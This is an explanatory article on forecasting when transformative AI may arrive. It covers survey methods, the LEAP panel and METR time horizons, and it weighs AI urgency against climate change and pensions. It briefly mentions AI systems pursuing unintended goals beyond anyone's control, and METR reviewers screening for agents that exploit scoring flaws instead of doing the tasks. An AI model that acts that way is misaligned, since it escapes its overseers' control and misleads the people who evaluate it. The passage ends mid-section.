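# When transformative AI might arrive, and how its urgency compares with climate change and pensions

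## What is being forecast, and what makes a risk urgent

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters see a real chance of it arriving within a year or two, while others don't expect it until the second half of the century. The date matters because legislators need years to write rules and researchers need years to develop safeguards. People who want governments to attend to AI now usually argue that little of that time is left. Governments also have to deal with harms that build up gradually and that they can project with more confidence, such as climate change and the cost of pensions in an ageing population. Money, expertise and political attention that go to one of these problems are mostly unavailable for the others, so governments have to compare them, even if only by drawing up a budget.

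### The milestones

Forecasters use some terms to describe what AI can do and others, such as "transformative AI", to describe its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). Modellers often use a measurable version of this definition, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

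Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or beat skilled people at most cognitive work. Careful forecasters define "most" and "skilled" more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). It uses a strict definition of AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

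*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines two further terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents were told to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether they would be adopted.

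The same person can consistently give very different dates for these terms. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2032, meaning that AI will match experts at desk work. HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and nursing, and requires machines to do them more cheaply than people. That would take good, inexpensive robots, which the forecaster might not expect until perhaps 2045. Transformative AI could come before that if automated research alone sped up technology enough, or well after if firms and regulators were slow to adapt. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

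The expert panel's forecasts show such a spread. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The same group's median date for AGI in the strict sense above was 2050. That date is for the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

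Small changes of definition also matter, especially in forecasts that put AI only a few years away. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing at Planned Obsolescence, defines three thresholds by imagining how removing every human from AI research would affect the rate of progress. At "adequacy", AI systems could just about make some progress alone. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the humans. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, so the date for "AI that can do AI research" could fall anywhere in a range of about five years. Cotra estimates that the choice of definition can double or triple a median that is only a few years away.

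The definitions of HLMI and FAOL ought to give nearly the same date, because if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation is left. Yet the median dates in the survey are about seventy years apart (2047 and 2116). The survey's own wording rules out Sarma and colleagues' explanation, which is that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suspect that much of the gap comes from how the questions were framed. The two questions also went to groups of different sizes (1,714 and 774 people), so the gap should not be read as a typical respondent's considered view of how long FAOL would take to follow HLMI. HLMI also has a different definition in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, where it means AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the median date is 2030.

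Better definitions would still leave a good deal of disagreement. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares three forecasts made in 2023 by Cotra, the economic researcher Ege Erdil and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. All three estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their ranges of plausible dates overlapped a great deal, which is easy to miss when each forecast is given as a single year.

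### Timelines as probability distributions

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined milestone. The table shows a made-up example, as a forecaster might have written it at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% |
| 2030 | 8% | 36% |
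| 2031 | 7% | 43% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% (4% a year) | 63% |
| 2037–2056 | 22% | 85% |
| After 2056, or never | 15% | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2033. The chance of arrival within five years is 43%, and a long tail of 37% of the probability lies beyond 2036. A newspaper could accurately report that this forecaster thinks AI will most likely arrive in 2028, that the forecaster's central estimate is 2033, or that the milestone is probably more than five years off. Real timelines tend to have this lopsided shape because the event cannot happen earlier than today, while delays have no upper limit.

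*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of confusion between mode and median. It narrates how a fictional company, OpenBrain, develops superhuman AI, and many readers took its title as a prediction for 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians had been somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the scenario came out in April 2025 was 2028, and that of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

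The team published those figures because several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, had compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The actual delay was the change in each forecaster's median, from 2028 to December 2030 for Kokotajlo and from 2031 to January 2035 for Lifland. By its second-quarter update of 2026, the AI Futures Project was moving its dates slightly earlier again.

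Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story was set in 2027 because that year was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. When they published, he said, the whole team still considered it one of the most likely years, or close to it. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* advised readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities. The two descriptions are compatible, because the most likely year can come before most of the probability. In the invented table, 2028 is the most likely year, and 82% of the probability lies after it.

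Detailed scenarios also tend to be too fast, because assuming the most likely length for each step leaves out possible delays. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a three-in-four chance of taking one month and a one-in-four chance of taking three. A scenario that uses the most likely length for every step will last ten months. The average is fifteen months, and the chance that no step overruns is about 6%.

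Ord uses Kokotajlo's full 2026 distribution to show how little a single year conveys. The peak is in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that the forecaster has more or less no idea when it will happen. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast a little, but it is closer to the truth than "four years". Ord also expects that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will treat the subject as discredited.

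### Existential and slow risks

Many of these forecasters worry most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They fear that AI systems more capable than people could pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody could stop them. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that extinction alone is a poor definition of such a catastrophe, because physics makes extinction inevitable, so it counts as a catastrophe only if it comes too early. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a minister contrasted extinction with the disasters that economists usually study, such as depressions and wars, after which the survivors rebuild. Extinction leaves no later generation to repair the damage, so the loss includes everything that would otherwise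 have followed.

Slow risks are harms that build up over decades along a course that people can roughly project. The UK Government makes a similar distinction. Its national risk register covers "acute" risks, which the government describes as discrete events that call for an emergency response. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists 26 longer-term problems that gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. A chronic risk can also make acute ones worse, and the government gives the example of climate change and severe weather.

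Climate change is slow because its main cause, carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, accumulates. The gas stays in the air for centuries, and the warming depends roughly on the total people have emitted so far. Scientists can measure that total and project the effects of adding to it, although they are less sure how strongly the climate will respond and whether parts of it, such as the ice sheets, could change abruptly.

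Pension provision means securing an income for people who have stopped working. Many state schemes pay today's pensioners out of today's contributions, which becomes harder as the number of workers per pensioner falls. Other schemes invest each person's savings until retirement. Much of the future demand for pensions can be forecast, because everyone who will turn 65 in 2060 is already in their thirties. Investment returns, migration and lifespans are less certain. The harm is poverty in old age or a heavy burden on those still working, neither of which threatens human survival.

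### Four meanings of "urgent"

People who call a risk urgent may mean that the harm is large, that it will come soon, that action has to start soon, or that they lose a lot by waiting. The last sense is the most useful because it bears directly on whether to act now or later, and the other three are poor substitutes for it. The eventual end of the universe is as large a harm as anyone can name, but it is not urgent. If a harm is due next week but nobody can prevent or soften it, people lose nothing by waiting.

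The deadline for acting on a risk is the date of the harm minus the time the remedy takes, so it can fall long before the harm. Take a worker who wants savings of 300,000 at age 65, can put aside 6,000 at the end of each year, and earns 4% a year after inflation. After *n* years the savings are 6,000 × (1.04ⁿ − 1) / 0.04. They reach 300,000 when 1.04ⁿ equals 3, which takes about 28 years. The worker therefore has to start by age 37, about 28 years before any shortfall would occur. Governments face the same problem when they raise the pension age, because people close to retirement cannot go back and save more.

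Climate change has no single deadline of this kind. Each year of emissions adds some warming, and a power station built this year may keep emitting for decades, so waiting does damage even when no threshold is near.

With AI, the deadline for protective work is itself uncertain, and it may not coincide with the milestone in the forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems short of AGI could already be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity or biology. Ord says that the purpose of forecasting transformative AI is to learn when the protective work must be finished, and he prefers a milestone that tracks this deadline, even a vague one, to a more precise milestone that doesn't. How long the work takes then matters as much as the date. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book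 retains about 80% of its expected value.

In the invented timeline, if a safeguard takes five years to build and work starts at the end of 2026, there is a 43% chance that AI arrives first. Starting two years later raises that chance to 51%, though the delay would do less harm if people used the time to learn how to build a better safeguard. Ord doubts that waiting would settle the central question, because the uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events are close, when only blunt responses remain. His argument against waiting is strong for work with a long lead time, but weaker for measures that governments can adjust as they go. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They would tie safety and security measures to what AI can do, since a dangerous capability can cause harm before it is widely used, but they think labour and education policy can follow visible changes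 in the economy. A minister could therefore reasonably use the same forecast to start on safeguards this year and leave retraining schemes until later.

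## Asking researchers and forecasters for dates

Many published timelines come from expert elicitation, which means asking knowledgeable people for estimates and combining their answers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites a new sample of thousands of AI researchers to take each of its surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same group every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so it can see when members change their minds.

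### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites every author it can contact from a set of leading AI conferences and journals, which grew from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023. Each participant sees only some of the questions, which keeps the survey short. Because these questions are chosen at random, the groups answering different questions should hold similar views.

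Every question about dates has two versions, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. Half of the respondents receive the first version, which lists three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and estimate how many years it will be until the milestone is that likely to have arrived. The other half receive three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate how likely the milestone is within each.

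Suppose that Ana, an invented respondent to the 2023 survey, receives the fixed-probabilities version of the question about HLMI (unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people). Ana puts a 10% chance on HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. These are also the median answers of the real respondents who received this version, according to a reanalysis of the data by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

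Ana has said nothing about the other years, so AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three answers. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that begin at zero and have the long right-hand tail typical of timelines. The probability density at *t* years after the survey is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where *k* controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and the denominator makes the total probability 100%. A computer looks for the values of *k* and θ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between Ana's three probabilities and the curve's. For Ana, *k* is about 1.6 and θ about 16 years. The resulting curve gives HLMI a chance of just under 10% within 5 years, just over 50% within 20 and 89% within 50, so it passes close to Ana's answers without matching them exactly. It also gives a 24% chance within 10 years, a figure that Ana never stated.

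AI Impacts then combines the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year. The table shows this for Ana and two other invented respondents.

| | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 94% |
| Ben | 5% | 90% |
| Chloe | 2% | 10% |
| Average | 19% | 65% |
| Median | 5% | 90% |

The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not the average of the dates people gave or the date a typical person gave. Averaging the dates would not work because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years in the fixed-probabilities version, but Adamczewski found that the average was 1,310 years.

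### What the surveys have found since 2016

For each of the first three surveys, the next table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50% for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers occupations instead of tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

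The FAOL date from the 2016 survey comes from the background to a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*. The other dates come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts first published 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, then changed it by a year after cleaning the data.

The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The wording of the question stayed the same, and Grace and colleagues found that adding four more publication venues had no notable effect on opinion. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% dates moved earlier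 by an average of one year, though 11 of them moved later.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the expected dates moved earlier, as they did in 2023. But respondents answered before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, so even the latest survey is a dated record of what researchers think. The 2023 figures, still widely quoted, are more than three years old.

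### Why the wording changes the answer

If people had settled beliefs about HLMI, the two framings would give the same result. Ana's curve implies about a 24% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 82% within 40. The real respondents who received the fixed-years version of the question, which asked about those three periods, gave median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. So a minister who asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years could be told 10% or 24%, depending on which half of the sample answered.

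In the combined results, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years expected an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities expected it within 34. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in the earlier surveys. The effect also appears for single jobs. Respondents given fixed years put the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 at 50%, but about 85% of those given fixed probabilities expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

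One possible cause is that people take the numbers in the question as a hint. Someone who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume that the interesting changes happen across that period and spread the probability accordingly. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The result lies between two very different answers, and no separate evidence supports it.

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 survey is a larger version of the same problem. The way AI Impacts processes the answers cannot explain most of the gap. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL, a gap of 50 years before AI Impacts fitted any curves. Differences between the two groups of respondents are also an unlikely cause, because AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random.

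The lead-up to the two questions differed. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics, the category that includes their own jobs. Thinking of a difficult case just beforehand could easily have made their FAOL date later. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues add that some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption.

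*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews several explanations and finds none fully satisfactory. It argues that most AI researchers do not have clear and consistent predictions about the future of AI. This is probably the best general explanation, since it would account for both the effect of fixed years and the gap. It does not show which of the two dates is closer to the truth. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the earlier questions about jobs, and with the same assumption about science.

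Anyone reporting the survey has to choose between dates that are decades apart, one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and one for full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave only the HLMI date and acknowledged that leaving out FAOL biased the result. Adamczewski found that others have also reported HLMI far more often than FAOL. A reader who knows only the HLMI date will think that researchers expect full automation much sooner than their answers as a whole imply.

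### Combining people who disagree

Adamczewski's reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two questions about the same event and merges them. It also replaces the average with the median. The table compares its results with those from the original method.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
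| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 in the second row is Adamczewski's figure. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The same answers can therefore yield a central date of 2047 or 2073. The combined forecast also has a narrower range than either of the others, mostly because it uses the median rather than because the experts are more certain. With the three invented respondents, the median was below the average at 20 years and above it at 60, so the median curve starts lower and climbs faster. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone in the reanalysis.

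It is hard to say whether the median or the average is the right way to combine forecasts. The median doesn't reflect how far the minority is from everyone else, so if 49% of respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and 51% were certain that it would not, the median would be 0%. The average would be 49%, but averages barely register the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, almost the same, even though the lower forecast in the second pair is a tenth of the one in the first.

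Statisticians sometimes deal with this by averaging odds instead of probabilities. For two people, they multiply the odds together and take the square root, which gives about 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This fails on the survey data because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such value forces the result to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, because the curve is the same whether one takes the median of the years or of the probabilities. In the reanalysis, Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that this is an improvement.

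Merging the two milestones is also debatable. It avoids choosing just one of them for the headline result, and Adamczewski has moderate confidence in it. But if the warm-up questions distorted the answers about FAOL, merging carries that distortion into the main result.

The choice of curve matters less. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through three points. In one bad case, a respondent put 90% on the milestone arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all the answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

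No method of combining the answers can remove the disagreement between them. A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Opinions about FAOL are even more divided, with one large group near 0% and another near 100% for the years 2080 and 2100. An average near the middle describes almost nobody in either group. The respondents do not seem fully aware of how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% "A lot".

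For these reasons, Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve and, where there is room, the spread of opinion. A short summary could be that the experts surveyed in 2023 thought full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103. This is harder to remember than a single year, but it would have prevented much confusion.

### Who answers, and who does not

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the results may have been biased towards alarm. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many researchers are not very worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

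Non-response could have a large effect on the average. Suppose the 15% who took part gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by some year, and the 85% who didn't would have given 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 33%.

In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Grace argues that this kind of bias is probably small. The invitation obscured the topic, so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views on AI risk. AI Impacts also offered payment and sent repeated reminders, which should bring in people with less interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. Grace also cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys with very long invitation lists could expect about 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues,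 had a response rate of 4%.

AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not responded, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had taken part at similar rates. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because two researchers of the same age, country and seniority can hold different views about AI. Hiding the survey's topic is a stronger defence against bias. The direction of any bias is also easier to guess for questions about risk than for questions about dates. Sarma and colleagues point to a different kind of selection, in which surveys of AI researchers attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That would make the dates too early, whether or not those people are worried about AI.

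Even if everyone responded, a survey's results would depend on who was invited. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so the mix of countries affects the result. The type of employer may matter too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading AI companies about whether automated research would lead to explosive growth. Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their own products. When a survey samples published authors, the balance between the two groups depends on how many of each published that year.

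### A panel that answers every month

LEAP avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the panel's aim as mapping the full range of views among experts and the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

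The panel disagrees as widely as the survey respondents do. In the first results, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised, the most optimistic quarter of experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who had predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

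Wave 8 of the panel's survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A standing panel has the advantage that the same people can answer again, so a change in the sample cannot explain this rise. The rise was modest, and 11% of participants lowered their forecasts by more than a level.

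On average, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect by 2040 at least as large as that of agriculture. An effect of that size is close to the definition of transformative AI.

In Wave 8, the panel also forecast AGI in the strict sense. Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

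It would be a mistake to read the experts' answers as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply:

chance by year *t* = 80% × (chance by year *t*, if it happens before 2100)

The experts' conditional forecast reached 25% in 2039, 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% for those years. If the overall chance rises in a straight line from 2050 to 2065, it reaches 50% in the middle of 2057, which is the overall median. The superforecasters' overall median must be later than 2047 for the same reason.

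This is an approximation, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. An expert who thought AGI almost certain may also have given an early date, so an exact figure would require each person's answers to both questions. The correction is still worth making because it adds about seven years, more than twice the difference between the experts and the superforecasters.

### Forecasting the panel's opinion

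LEAP's first report caused a dispute because it treated a forecast of what the panel would say as a forecast of what would happen. The organisers had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panellists what share of the panel would later say the world most resembled each one. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated that claim.

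The two statements can differ greatly. Suppose every expert is sure that in 2030 exactly 23 out of 100 panellists will choose the rapid scenario, because a minority always sees things that way. The average answer is 23%, although every expert thinks there is no chance that the whole panel will choose it. Now suppose the experts see a 23% chance of progress so obvious that all 100 panellists choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise expect nobody to. The average answer is again 23%, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart.

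A user of the Effective Altruism Forum called titotal played a large part in pressing this objection. The organisers accepted it and changed the report and their forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but hard to use, because a policymaker wants to know how likely rapid progress is, and the question does not measure that.

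The AGI question in Wave 8 is better in this respect because it asks for the probability of a definite event, a majority vote by the panel. But the panel might take years to accept that a system meets the definition, or a majority might accept it too soon after an impressive demonstration. The panel's membership will also have changed completely long before 2100. In their summary's heading, the organisers leave out the vote and say that most experts expect AGI before 2100. This is a smaller simplification than the earlier one, since the vote would probably come some time after AGI arrives, but strictly the dates are for the vote.

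There is a good reason for using a vote. No existing test could show that a system outperforms professionals in every desk job, and a question that nobody can settle is a poor one for forecasters. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions and revise them at any time, uses a list of tests instead. Its main question about general AI requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose it can send text, images and sound;
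- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a broad exam of academic knowledge, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

These criteria are more concrete than a vote, but they describe a different milestone. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, whereas a system that could do every desk job would fail the Metaculus test if it could not build the car. A system could also pass all four tests and still be too expensive or unreliable to replace an accountant. A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has no robotics requirement and sets easier tests. Comparing Metaculus dates with LEAP's, or with each other, therefore requires knowing which question each date comes from.

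### Forecasting without feedback

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, the forecaster can check whether it rained about 70% of the time and adjust. Nobody has had this kind of practice with HLMI or AGI, which will each arrive at most once. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill.

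A large sample does not correct an error that respondents share. If 1,000 people each make an independent error of about 20 years, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by about 0.6 years (20/√1,000). But if all of them are 20 years too late for the same reason, perhaps because they have read the same papers and share the same doubts, the average is also 20 years too late. Grace and colleagues also warn that the margin of error around their forecast shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because respondents agreed more.

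A large survey is good at recording what researchers believe, including how widely they disagree and, if it is repeated with the same wording, when their views change. The 13-year jump is good evidence that ChatGPT and its successors surprised many researchers. It is weaker evidence about when HLMI will arrive, since the same researchers could be overreacting to a striking year or still adjusting too slowly.

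LEAP and Metaculus also ask about events a few months or years away, so their organisers can score the answers and see who was right. Superforecasters earned their reputation by scoring well, mostly on geopolitical questions, but their skill has not carried over well to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts had.

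Scores for short-range forecasts have limits too. A panellist can predict next year's test results by assuming that recent trends continue, but doing so accurately is weak evidence that the trends will last until 2045 or that good test results will lead to AGI. Scores can still show that a view of AI keeps producing wrong predictions. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2060 because progress is about to slow should also be willing to say what AI will be unable to do next year. If AI then does it, the forecaster has a reason to reconsider the 2060 date.

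## Extending trends in what AI systems can do

Forecasters can also measure what successive AI systems can do and extend the trend. This relies less on opinion than a survey does, but someone still has to judge how long the trend will last and what level of performance counts as AGI or another milestone. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the AI takes.

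### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes nine, the geometric mean is three hours (the square root of 1 × 9), while the ordinary average is five.

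Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically had about four human attempts at each of its 228 tasks. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human time, for instance because too few people succeeded.

METR then has the AI attempt each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Reviewers look for attempts in which the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

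Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of human time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p(t)* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the chance is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

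h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. It completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If its β were 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes. Real systems can have curves this flat. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of just under 0.6.

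The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

h(m) = h₀ × 2^(m/D)

Here *h₀* is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth is a finding and not an assumption of the method, because METR does not use release dates when it fits the curves for individual models.

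METR found that an exponential fitted its original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity on a particular date. METR does not try to fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would give very different ceilings, and the data cannot rule out a later slowdown.

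A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the AI with a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who must learn about a project from its instructions. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

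### From seven months to 3.6

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019. By August 2025 progress appeared faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

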